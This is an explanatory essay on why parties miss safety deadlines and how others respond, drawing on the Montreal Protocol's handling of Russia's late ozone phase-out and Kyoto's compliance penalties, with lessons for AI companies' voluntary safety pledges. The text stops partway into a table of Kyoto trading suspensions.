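# What happens when parties miss safety deadlines, with lessons for frontier AI commitments

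## Why parties miss safety deadlines and how others can respond

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December 2026 to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, so how much those dates matter will depend on how the White House, the public and the other signatories respond if a company is late.

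A safety deadline is a date by which a government, company or other party must reduce a danger. Treaties have set such deadlines for ending the use of ozone-depleting chemicals and for destroying chemical weapons, and the United States Congress set one for fitting automatic braking systems to trains. Parties often miss these deadlines. If they face no consequences and others notice, the date becomes a soft deadline, one that parties expect to be able to miss with little or no penalty. Harsh treatment also does harm, since some late parties did everything they could.

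A deadline can be fixed-date or triggered. A fixed-date deadline falls on a named calendar day, as in the auditor pledge. A triggered deadline falls when some event occurs, on a day nobody knows in advance. The main AI examples of triggered deadlines are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards they will apply when a model reaches them.

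It is easy to tell when a fixed deadline has passed. With a deadline triggered by an event, someone must first establish that the event happened, and this is often the same party that must then pay for the safeguards. That party has a reason to test late or to read a borderline result as negative. But a triggered deadline comes sooner if the danger does, while a fixed date for a fast-moving technology can easily arrive after the harm.

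### Four causes of a miss

The most forgivable reason for missing a deadline is that the party lacks the money, equipment, expertise or administrative capacity to do what it promised. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), an article by two American lawyers on why states keep or break treaties, compares a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which any government, however poor, can obey by not testing, with a promise to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent. The emissions cut is much harder because the pollution comes from power stations and cars, so the government needs laws, inspectors and budgets before emissions fall.

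Unwillingness is the opposite case. The party could comply on time and decides that delay is cheaper.

A state may fail to comply because it lacks capacity or because it intentionally or negligently disregards its obligations, as Handl noted in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations*. In practice the two causes overlap, because negligence can lead to incapacity. A party that puts off the work for four of its five years cannot finish by the due date, but that incapacity is its own doing. Others can't see this by looking only at the due date, which is one reason to set milestones (dated, checkable steps towards full compliance). If a party misses the first milestone, others can see that it started late while there is still time to act.

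A third cause is an unclear rule. The 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and Chayes and Chayes judged that lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the treaty. The AI companies' deadlines for internal controls have a similar problem. According to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the "critical areas" that the controls must cover still had no complete definition when the companies accepted the dates, so it could be impossible to tell whether a company had met its deadline.

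Finally, the date may never have been feasible. Large social and economic changes take years, and Chayes and Chayes pointed out that sensible drafters allow for this, as the START treaty did by spreading its cuts in strategic nuclear weapons over seven years, in phases of three, two and two. When drafters pick a date for its political appeal, the resulting misses look like incapacity. Comparing the late party with others in a similar position helps distinguish the two causes, because a party that missed a date most others met has a problem of its own, while a date that almost everyone missed was probably infeasible.

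Sorting missed deadlines by cause is difficult because an unwilling party will claim one of the other three causes. Chayes and Chayes, thinking as lawyers, called ambiguity, incapacity and time lag "defenses", meaning excuses that a party offers and others may accept or reject. A party whose excuse is valid has not, strictly speaking, committed a violation.

### Five responses

An extension is a later deadline that the rules allow for a party that has missed, or expects to miss, the original one. It suits a party that is making real progress and mainly needs more time. An extension alone does not help a party that lacks the means to comply, and it gives an unwilling party the delay it wanted unless it includes milestones.

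Capacity assistance means money, equipment or expertise for a party that cannot comply unaided. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption of the main ones. Shaming the others would not have produced the missing data. Chayes and Chayes recount that an expert group investigated and found that most were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

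Naming is the public identification of a party as late or non-compliant. It works partly by giving other parties information. In the standard theory, as Dai describes it, international institutions report who is complying so that other states can reciprocate or adjust their opinion of the laggard. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) provides some evidence on a mild form of naming. A non-compliance procedure is a treaty's standing process for examining a party that has not met its obligations and deciding what to do. In 16 cases, the committee that ran the Montreal procedure invited parties that persistently failed to report data to explain themselves. Four did not cooperate, while half of the parties that the committee questioned supplied some data at the meeting or shortly before it. That is a decent response to a letter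 and a meeting, but reporting takes little effort. Victor found that the committee's direct influence showed only where parties could come into compliance fairly easily.

A sanction can be a penalty, such as a fine, a trade restriction or the loss of a right, or it can be the withdrawal of assistance. Victor records only one threat to cut off a country's money from the ozone treaty's fund. It was made against Mauritania and produced almost immediate results. This is only one case, but it suggests that a body that provides assistance can gain leverage by threatening to withdraw it.

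The last response is to change the rule. Unlike an extension, this applies to everyone, whether the parties clarify a vague duty, replace an unworkable one, or move the date. Sometimes this is the honest course because the fault lies with the rule. A proposed framework for compliance reviews at the IATTC, the commission that manages tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific, would have reviewers look both for members that need technical help and for resolutions that need improvement. The danger is that parties that spent money to meet the deadline see it moved for those that did not.

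The responses are also combined, usually in sequence. Non-compliance procedures in environmental treaties aim first to assist and can end in harsher measures, including suspension of a party's rights under the treaty, according to *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy*. People have long argued about how early to use those harsher measures.

### Management or enforcement

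Chayes and Chayes argued for what scholars now call the management approach, the view that most non-compliance comes from incapacity or unclear rules and is best met with help and dialogue. They assume that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this, but say that a sceptic can't prove that states keep only the agreements that suit them either. They give three reasons why their assumption is plausible. Officials are busy and follow an established rule rather than recalculate its costs and benefits every year. States sign only what they consent to, normally after long negotiation at home and abroad. And governments, like people, mostly feel some obligation to obey the law.

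If that is right, sanctions are usually the wrong tool. They are expensive and hard to organise, and they may not work. They also don't clarify an ambiguous rule or provide a missing budget. Chayes and Chayes prefer technical and financial help, better ways of settling disputes about what a rule means, openness about who is doing what, and "jawboning". This means that other parties repeatedly make the late one explain itself, in public and in private, and deal with each excuse it gives. Eventually the party runs out of excuses and must either comply or defy the rule openly, which even powerful states dislike doing.

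They also think that a treaty can work despite a fair amount of lateness. Similarly, drivers on American interstates average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police mostly let them. The aim is to keep violations at an acceptable level, and parties need to push hard only when a breach threatens the whole treaty.

Their best example is another Soviet radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and in clear breach of the treaty. The United States raised it for years. The Soviet government first called it a space-tracking station, then admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. The treaty stayed in force throughout. Washington also linked the radar to progress on future arms agreements, so Moscow had something to lose, and the outcome was not purely a victory for persuasion.

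The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is generally high and penalties are rare, but deny that high compliance shows the rarity of penalties to be harmless. They give the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets matter. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that an orchestra that rarely rehearses will choose easier music.

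States choose their treaties in the same way, so a record without violations may only show that the treaties require little. Such a record doesn't measure what Downs and colleagues call "depth of cooperation", which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, several well-known agreements look shallow. The SALT II arms treaty cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

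This leads to the enforcement approach, the view that parties meet burdensome obligations only if breaking them would leave them worse off. Downs and colleagues illustrate it with two countries that have 100 percent tariffs and promise each other to lower them. Each is tempted to cheat, and each can punish cheating by temporarily raising its own tariffs again. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent tariff cut. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent.

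Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks on new tankers, which port officials could check by looking. Compliance became almost perfect. Chayes and Chayes credit the better rule. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day. Neither explanation works well alone, because port officials could not have detained ships for discharges they never saw, and owners would have had strong financial reasons to skip the tanks if nobody could detain their ships.

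The selection argument gives strong reason for caution about what a compliance rate can show, but it is weaker evidence that tougher penalties produce deeper cooperation. Downs and colleagues' best evidence for that effect is world trade, where the rules and the penalties tightened together in the 1990s. But the same negotiators chose both, so it is hard to tell which made the other possible. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined.

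Meeting deadlines for easy obligations is weak evidence that a party will meet them for harder ones. For example, if a company hires an auditor on time but had planned to hire one anyway, it has not yet shown what it will do when a safeguard would delay a product.

### What unexplained waivers teach other parties

The enforcement camp worries as much about the party that is watching as about the party that is late. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the damage could build up.

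Take a party that is able to comply on time. Delay would save it an amount D. If it is late, others impose a penalty of size S with probability p, so lateness costs it p × S on average. It complies on time if

D < p × S.

Downs and colleagues hold that a punishment must at least offset what the violator gains. Because punishment is uncertain, the penalty (S) multiplied by its probability (p) must at least equal the gain from delay (D). If D is 10 and S is 40, the break-even value of p is 10/40, or 0.25, so a party that puts the chance of a penalty above one in four will meet the deadline.

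Nobody publishes p, the chance that a miss is penalized, so the party has to infer it from how others are treated when they miss the deadline. If it starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its first estimate is 1/2. As it sees others miss the deadline, it can update that estimate with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of a penalty next time at (penalties seen + 1) / (misses seen + 2). After n unexplained waivers (misses that pass with no penalty and no stated reason) and no penalties, the estimate is p = 1/(n + 2).

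| Unexplained waivers seen | Estimated p | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 20 | Comply on time |
| 1 | 1/3 | 13.3 | Comply on time |
| 2 | 1/4 | 10 | No difference |
| 3 | 1/5 | 8 | Wait |

After two waivers, the party is indifferent between meeting the deadline and waiting, and after a third it does better by waiting, even though the official penalty is still 40 and its own costs have not changed.

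A party is indifferent between meeting and missing the deadline after n = S/D − 2 waivers, so a larger penalty S means it takes more waivers before the party prefers to miss the deadline. With D at 10, it takes six waivers to reach indifference if S is 80, but if S is below 20, the party prefers to miss the deadline even before the first waiver. Imposing the penalty once can restore much of the deterrent. If a penalty follows three waivers, the party's estimate of the chance of being penalized rises from 1/5 to 2/6, and meeting the deadline is the better choice again.

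Something like this may have happened with the Soviet radars. The United States did not react to the sites 400 kilometres inland, and Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this silence contributed to the decision to build at Krasnoyarsk, 300 kilometres further from a border. They present this as speculation, and it is only one case, but it is notable because it comes from the management side of the debate.

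The calculation applies only to parties that can choose whether to meet the deadline. No value of S makes an incapable party punctual, and a fine may leave it with even less money for the work. The calculation also omits reputation. Suppose that being publicly late means a reputational loss of 4, whether or not a penalty follows. The expected loss from lateness is then 4 + p × 40, the break-even p falls to 0.15, and it takes five waivers instead of three before waiting is the better choice. When Japan joined a ban on ivory imports in 1989, the head of its environment agency said the reason was to avoid isolation in the international community, though the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions. The reputational loss probably shrinks as more parties miss a date, since being the tenth to miss it is less embarrassing than being the first.

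Parties also can't simply set S as high as the calculation implies, because they may face the penalties themselves. Victor found that some members of the Montreal Protocol, unsure whether they could meet its requirements, were reluctant to give its non-compliance procedure more power. Downs and colleagues describe the same reluctance in trade, where leaders keep penalties low enough that they can break the rules when they need to for electoral reasons.

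The formula's most important omission for policy is that it does not separate explained misses from unexplained ones. It counts every unpunished miss as a sign that penalties are unlikely, which a sensible observer would not do. If a late party proves a real obstacle and receives an extension with conditions, a party without that obstacle learns very little about how others would treat its own delay. This holds only if the proof and the conditions are public, because outsiders cannot tell a private understanding from a waiver. Victor describes an attempt at a conditional extension for Russia, which gave notice in 1995 that it would not meet its ozone obligations. The international fund that was to pay for the work made its money conditional on the treaty committee's approval of a plan for returning to compliance.

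## The Montreal Protocol and Russia's missed ozone phase-out

Russia's notice that it would miss its ozone obligations was the first big test of how the Montreal Protocol deals with late parties. The main deadline was 1 January 1996, but Russia did not stop making the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered until the end of 2000. During those five years, the other parties refused to move the date, restricted Russia's exports, supported aid to Russia and reviewed its progress every year.

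### The obligations and the deadlines

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, and much of both reached the upper atmosphere from industrial chemicals called CFCs, used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. One chlorine atom can react with up to 100,000 ozone molecules, according to the GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009). The GEF, or Global Environment Facility, is the international fund that paid for much of Russia's phase-out.

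Some of these chemicals destroy far more ozone than others, so governments count them in ODP tonnes. ODP, or ozone depletion potential, is how much ozone a tonne of a chemical destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam.

ODP tonnes = tonnes × ODP

CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition. Halon 1301 has an ODP of 10, so one tonne counts as ten ODP tonnes. HCFC-22, a refrigerant, has an ODP of 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it count as one ODP tonne.

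The protocol defines "consumption" as a country's production plus imports minus exports, which is the new supply in a given year. A factory that fills a warehouse in 2000 and sells from it until 2003 adds to consumption only in 2000.

In 1987 the industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. As the science grew more alarming, they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and then, at Copenhagen in 1992, moved the deadline forward to 1 January 1996, with halons due two years earlier. The treaty makes such changes easy because an adjustment, which speeds up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, binds every party automatically, whereas an amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the governments that ratify it.

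*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996), a legal study, traces what this meant for Russia. The Soviet Union had joined the protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country. Russia ratified the stricter 1990 terms in January 1992, within weeks of the Soviet collapse, when its deadline was eight years away. By the end of 1992 it had little more than three years left, although it had not ratified the Copenhagen amendment.

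Developing countries got a later schedule. They had to freeze their CFC consumption in 1999 at its average level for 1995 to 1997, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it in 2010. They could also draw on the Multilateral Fund, which started with $240 million and uses contributions from industrialised parties to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Russia did not qualify, because of its economic profile and its high CFC use and production. It was supposed to contribute to the fund, and by April 1996 it was more than $54 million behind. Russian officials complained that their country was "now poorer than many of those whom [it] is required to help". They had a point, since by one measure Brazil had a higher income per person than Russia and could still draw on the fund.

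### The non-compliance procedure

The negotiators of the 1987 Montreal Protocol left largely undecided how to treat parties that missed deadlines. Victor recounts that the United States proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the talks, which some Europeans took for a tactic to clutter the agenda. The parties settled for one short article promising to work out the details later. A group of lawyers drew up an interim procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992, after Norway and others asked for something tougher. Environmental treaties already had clauses for settling disputes, but Victor found that no government had ever used one, despite many breaches.

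A case can begin in three ways. One party can report its doubts about another. The treaty's secretariat can raise a concern, though Victor describes it as highly reluctant to do so. Or a party can report itself, explaining why it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The first formal cases, in 1995, all began with parties reporting themselves.

The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of representatives of ten governments. The Committee questions the party, asks for data and plans, looks for an "amicable solution" and recommends what to do. It can't impose anything, and its members aren't independent judges. When it took up the Russian case in August 1995, two of the five countries under discussion, Russia and Bulgaria, were sitting on it, according to the *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) from the United Nations Environment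 Programme (UNEP), which houses the treaty's secretariat.

The decision belongs to the Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of all member governments. It works from an "indicative list" of measures under three headings:

- A: assistance, such as money, technology, training or help with collecting data
- B: cautions
- C: suspension of specific rights under the treaty, including rights to trade or to receive funding

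Whether the parties had to try these in order became one of the arguments in the Russian case.

### Russia's warning and decision VII/18

In October 1994, Russia first said it might miss the deadline. In May 1995 it made a joint statement with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and its prime minister followed with a letter. The Committee chose to treat these communications as a self-report, although formally they were not. Werksman calls this a bold step, and Russia went along with it. The decision mattered because it opened the case four months before the deadline, while there was still something to negotiate.

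A panel of technical experts told the Committee that it expected Russia, Belarus and Ukraine to be about four years late, Bulgaria and Poland about two years, and the other Central European countries only months.

Russia wanted up to five extra years, no new limits on its trade, and money. Its minister told the other parties that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the treaty, though Russia had ratified the 1990 terms in its own name. The minister also called the Soviet collapse *force majeure*, an event beyond a party's control that excuses it from meeting its obligations. Werksman thought legal opinion was too divided to say whether that defence would hold. He concluded that Russia raised the point mainly to win sympathy, since it never tried to leave the treaty.

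These arguments reflected a largely genuine inability to comply. Russia had met its earlier limits, but it admitted that this was because industrial output had slumped, not because of any policy. Its factories still used ozone-depleting chemicals. Once the economy recovered, Russia would have to hold back production, import expensive substitutes or break the treaty.

The Committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring and trade, so the recommendations went to the parties' meeting in Vienna in December 1995 without Russia's consent. In UNEP's *Decision VII/18*, the parties noted that they expected Russia to be in breach in 1996, recommended international aid, and asked for annual progress reports. They made payment of the aid depend on Russia settling with the Committee any questions about its reports or conduct.

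The trade clause was oddly indirect. The parties "allowed" Russia to keep exporting to industrialised members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics, provided that nobody resold the goods. This implied a ban on sales to other industrialised countries but didn't state one, and Werksman was unsure whether the final wording banned anything. Several developing countries, which competed with Russia to supply these chemicals, had pushed for a wider ban.

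Russia objected strongly and demanded a vote, arguing that the parties had to work through the listed measures in order, from assistance to cautions, before they restricted its trade. The secretariat replied that, by the treaty's practice, a decision with only one objector still passed by consensus. The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the legal status of the Multilateral Fund. If they had accepted Russia's view, any party that missed a deadline could have blocked the response to it.

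The parties also refused the extension. The Committee found nothing in the treaty that let it move the date for a single party, and the Meeting of the Parties did not create such a power. The Meeting accepted in practice that Russia would be late, but left the 1996 date in force. Russia then took almost exactly the five years it had asked for, but the refusal still mattered because Russia remained in breach. It had to keep explaining itself, and no other country could cite the case as a precedent for a new date.

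### Aid in instalments

The GEF, a funder outside the treaty, gave the Committee most of its leverage. It funded only countries that had ratified the 1990 terms, and a country already in the non-compliance procedure also needed the Committee's endorsement. The GEF's governing council split Russia's money into three instalments. The first, of $8.6 million, entered the GEF's programme before the Vienna meeting, on the understanding that Russia would present a national phase-out plan there. The council then put further ozone projects on hold, mainly because developing countries objected that former communist states might use up the GEF's money while failing to pay into the Multilateral Fund. It later approved the second instalment on condition that Russia answered the Committee's questions satisfactorily.

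Yearly reviews followed. In UNEP's *Decision VIII/25* (1996), the parties formally found Russia in breach and kept the aid conditional. A year later, in *Decision IX/31*, they noted that Russia had limited its exports since July 1996, and they again supported funding. The index to UNEP's *Recommendations of the Implementation Committee of the Montreal Protocol (1990-2000)* (2002) lists recommendations on Russia from eleven meetings.

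UNEP's *Decision X/26* set much more precise terms in 1998. The parties welcomed a fall in Russia's CFC consumption from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, and recorded that Russia had agreed to consume no more than 6,280 ODP tonnes of the main CFCs and 960 of halons in 1999, and to stop producing and consuming both by 1 June 2000. As long as Russia kept to these dates, the parties would treat it like a party in good standing and support its funding. If it failed, they would consider measures under heading C, including cutting off the supply of CFCs and halons.

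The aid programme paid companies that used CFCs to switch but did nothing about the companies that made them. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004), the Bank's own account of the project it ran for the GEF, explains that users were slow to convert while cheap CFCs remained on sale, and that producers would keep supplying them unless they had a financial reason to stop. The Bank therefore organised a separate deal, signed in October 1998, to compensate seven Russian producers for closing. The government also banned production from 20 December 2000, according to *West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, a report from the environmental news site edie. The companies were paid only after checks confirmed the closures, and the Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*.

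So Russia missed the June 2000 date as well, by about six months. Output also rose steeply before the plants shut:

| Year | Russian production, ODP tonnes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 74,513 | Russia ratifies the 1990 terms |
| 1996 | 16,770 (CFCs only) | The deadline passes and the GEF grant begins |
| 1998 | 14,196 | Donors agree to pay for closure |
| 1999 | 18,778 | The economy starts to recover |
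| 2000 | 28,975 | Last year of production |

The GEF Evaluation Office attributes the increase to stockpiling for domestic use and export. The closing date was announced two years ahead, which gave producers and customers a strong reason to stock up, and the definition of consumption allowed them to use those stocks later without exceeding any limit.

The GEF gave $52.4 million in grants, including $7.8 million for the closure deal, and other donors supplied the rest of that deal's roughly $27 million. Russian companies contributed $24.3 million and the Russian government nothing, so the whole effort cost about $95 million. The World Bank believes the closure was the cheapest of its kind, at 90 cents per kilogram of ODP. That figure makes the closure look cheaper than it was, because it divides the cost by the unusually high output of 2000. Dividing by the output of 1998, when the donors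 signed, gives about $1.85 per kilogram.

Some money was wasted. Altaivitaminy, a medical aerosol company, accepted new equipment from the GEF but kept using CFCs. The World Bank rated its own performance satisfactory and the Russian government's unsatisfactory. It blamed the environment ministry's delays for the loss of about $7.7 million in available grants.

### How much was due to aid

Most of the fall in consumption came before the aid. Russia used about 70,000 tonnes of these chemicals in 1990, according to a World Bank document on the closure period, and 13,955 ODP tonnes in 1996, a drop of about 80 percent. The GEF grant took effect only at the end of September 1996. GEF equipment therefore contributed little to the fall from 20,990 to 12,345 ODP tonnes of CFCs that the parties praised in 1998, though the prospect of money may have encouraged planning. The economy had changed, and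 Russian factories made fewer than 1.2 million refrigerators in 1996, down from about 3.5 million in 1993.

The GEF Evaluation Office tried to separate the effects of the economic slump and the funding by comparing consumption of ozone-depleting substances with national income. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities move in perfect step, and −1 means that they move in exactly opposite directions. Russia's correlation was 0.98 from 1990 to 1996 and −0.68 from 1997 to 2000, and the office concluded that the funding had broken the link between growth and ozone damage. The first figure is convincing evidence that the slump drove the early fall in consumption. The second is based on only four yearly figures, and a correlation that strong would appear by chance about one time in three in so small a sample.

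The better argument for the aid is that it made the fall in CFC output permanent, although the economic slump had caused most of that fall. By 1999 the economy was growing again and CFC output was rising with it. Seven companies had the capacity to make 140,000 ODP tonnes a year, nearly five times what they made even in 2000. Without the deal to close that capacity, Russia could have undone much of the earlier reduction.

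The grants to companies that used CFCs are harder to credit with protecting ozone. In 1995, the treaty's technical panel observed that "doing nothing could speed up the phase out process" by bankrupting these companies, but it advised against this because thousands of people would lose their jobs. The World Bank also judged that few of the large users would have survived without the project. If so, much of this money saved businesses that would otherwise have closed and stopped using CFCs. The grants may still have been worthwhile, because a government facing mass layoffs could well have kept the CFC plants open.

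The trade limits probably had the least effect. They exempted the former Soviet republics, Russia's traditional customers, and Russia was still exporting to developing countries in 1997. They also did not stop production from doubling between 1998 and 2000. The treaty's restrictions on trade in these chemicals with countries outside it may have mattered more, because Russia would have lost markets by withdrawing. Werksman gives this as one reason Russia stayed and negotiated.

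### Other late parties, then and now

Oberthür's *Study of Impacts of GEF Activities on Phase-Out of Ozone Depleting Substances* covers 14 former communist countries that received GEF money, eleven of which had been in breach at some point. Bulgaria and Poland were back in compliance by 1997 or 1998, about as the technical panel had forecast, and the Czech Republic nearly was. These countries had all been through a similar economic shock, so the eleven breaches should not be read as copying Russia. Those hoping to join the European Union had a second reason to hurry, because membership meant adopting its ozone laws, and the GEF Evaluation Office found that they generally did better.

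The parties' patience had limits. Ukraine asked to keep importing CFCs until 2010 to service old refrigerators, and the parties refused. Ukraine then ended its consumption by 2002, apart from CFC imports that the parties exempted for medical aerosols.

Cases today are much smaller and mostly concern HCFCs, the milder substitutes for CFCs that the parties are now phasing out. In 2025 Israel reported consuming 4.33 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.6. The Committee gave it until 31 March 2026 to submit a plan, according to UNEP's list of the Committee's recommendations. Also in 2025, the Committee congratulated Libya on returning to compliance under a plan that the parties had accepted ten years earlier. At their 2025 meeting, the parties also took decisions on Mali, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Tajikistan, Zambia and North Korea.

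North Korea had promised to produce no more than 24.80 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2021 but reported 24.81. The Committee noted "with serious concern" that North Korea had not explained the difference. Larger breaches followed in 2023 and 2024. The Committee then reminded North Korea that the parties could consider heading C and act to cut off its supply, in nearly the same words the parties had used to Russia in 1998. The Committee said it would recommend this step if North Korea did not respond.

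### What self-reported data can miss

All of these cases began with figures that a government supplied about itself. Victor saw a weakness in 1996 in how the Committee handled such data, because nearly all of its work on data concerned missing reports and it paid little attention to whether the reports it received were accurate. He added that accuracy had not yet been much of a problem for ozone.

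In Decision VII/18 the parties recorded that Russia was in compliance in 1995. That is hard to reconcile with the January 1994 halon deadline, because Russia still consumed 926 ODP tonnes of halons in 1996. Smuggling was also widespread. Werksman cites an estimate that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the Union's legal production limit for that year. In 2009 companies told the GEF's evaluators that CFCs were easy to buy in Russia, with labels suggesting that they came from China.

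Measurements of the air revealed the largest known failure. By 2010 governments were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, so its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen at an increasing rate. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. Old foam and refrigerators could not easily account for this, so the team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

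A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source to eastern China. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from there. Working backwards with weather models, the team estimated that the region's emissions were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

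CFC-11 has an ODP of 1, so this was an increase of about 7,000 ODP tonnes a year, more than half of Russia's CFC consumption in 1996. It never appeared in the reports that governments sent to the secretariat, even though the same procedure could detect an excess of a hundredth of a tonne in North Korea. China's figures could have been wrong without the government lying, because the illegal producers had no reason to tell it what they were making.

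Once the findings were public, China stepped up inspections and prosecutions, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level. Eastern China accounted for roughly half of the original increase. Researchers could not determine where the rest came from, partly because few other industrial regions have a monitoring station downwind.

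## Climate treaties: Kyoto's penalty and Paris's late national pledges

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty, limited the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. It had a fixed penalty and a committee that could impose it, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol settled how to treat Russia only weeks before it missed its deadline. Klaus Toepfer, then head of the UN Environment Programme, welcomed the Kyoto committee, saying the treaty now had "teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006). The Paris Agreement of 2015, now the main climate treaty, has no penalty for a late or broken pledge.

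### Kyoto's compliance committee

Kyoto gave each developed country an allowance, in tonnes, for its total emissions from 2008 to 2012. Countries that emitted less than their allowance could sell the surplus in one-tonne units. A country that emitted more could still meet its target by buying enough of these units, or credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, to cover the excess.

The UNFCCC, the UN body that oversees both climate treaties, set out the rules in *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005). They create a facilitative branch and an enforcement branch, each with ten members. Members serve as individuals, whereas the Montreal committee consists of governments. The facilitative branch gives advice, helps arrange money and technology, and warns countries that seem likely to miss their targets. The enforcement branch decides whether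 a country has exceeded its allowance, whether its emissions reporting is good enough, and whether it may take part in emissions trading.

Expert teams check every developed country's figures and can send a problem straight to the committee, so a case can start without one government accusing another. The enforcement branch normally has about 35 weeks to decide, and less when the right to trade emissions is at stake, according to UNFCCC's *An Introduction to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Mechanism*. If it finds a breach, it must apply the prescribed consequence. A country can appeal only over its emissions target, and only by arguing that the branch denied it due process. Other governments need a three-quarters majority to overturn the decision.

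### How the penalty works

Suppose a country has an allowance of 1,000 units and emits 1,100. After experts finish reviewing the last year's figures, it has 100 days to buy the missing 100 units. If it buys them, it has complied. If it doesn't, the enforcement branch declares it in breach and reduces its allowance for the next period:

deduction = 1.3 × excess = 1.3 × 100 = 130

If the next allowance would have been 950, the country gets 820. It must also submit a plan for meeting its next target, and it can't sell units until the branch restores that right.

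The extra 30 units work like interest on a loan. The country borrows 100 tonnes from its next allowance and gives back 130, or about 5.4 percent interest a year over five years. On cost alone, it should buy units now only if they cost less than 1.3 times what it expects to pay later. The penalty is fairly mild, and a government short of money might accept it.

The bigger weakness is that the penalty was deducted from a country's next allowance, which it might never have. Kyoto set allowances only up to 2012, governments had to negotiate the next round, and any of them could decline to take part. A country that declined would have no allowance from which to deduct the 130 units, so the penalty would have no effect. A country that stayed could try to offset the penalty by negotiating a larger allowance. If it wanted 950 units and owed 130, it could hold out for 1,080 and still have 950 after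 the deduction. The late country therefore had some control over S, the size of its penalty in the formula D < p × S.

### Suspensions for faulty reporting

The enforcement branch could also bar a country from carbon trading, a penalty that took effect at once. It first used this penalty against Greece, and The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading* called the punishment unprecedented.

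The Greek environment ministry had hired the National Observatory of Athens to compile its emissions figures. The contract ran out in early 2007 and the ministry did nothing to keep the work going, according to Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year*. A report due on 15 April 2007 arrived on 23 November. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008), dated 17 April, suspended Greece from emissions trading and gave it three months to produce a plan. Greece was filing on time again by then, but the committee's enforcement branch held that this alone did not prove that its system met the rules. The branch wanted evidence that the system would keep working through another change of staff or contractor.

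Greece got its trading rights back on 13 November 2008. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) records that by then ministry staff were working alongside a contractor on a five-year contract. The ministry had also named deputies to cover for people who left, and it kept its own archive of the data. Expert reviewers had visited Greece to check.

Five more countries went through the same process. The dates for Bulgaria come from The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Bulgaria under the Kyoto Protocol*, and those for the other four from the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2012).

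| Country | Suspended | Reinstated | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
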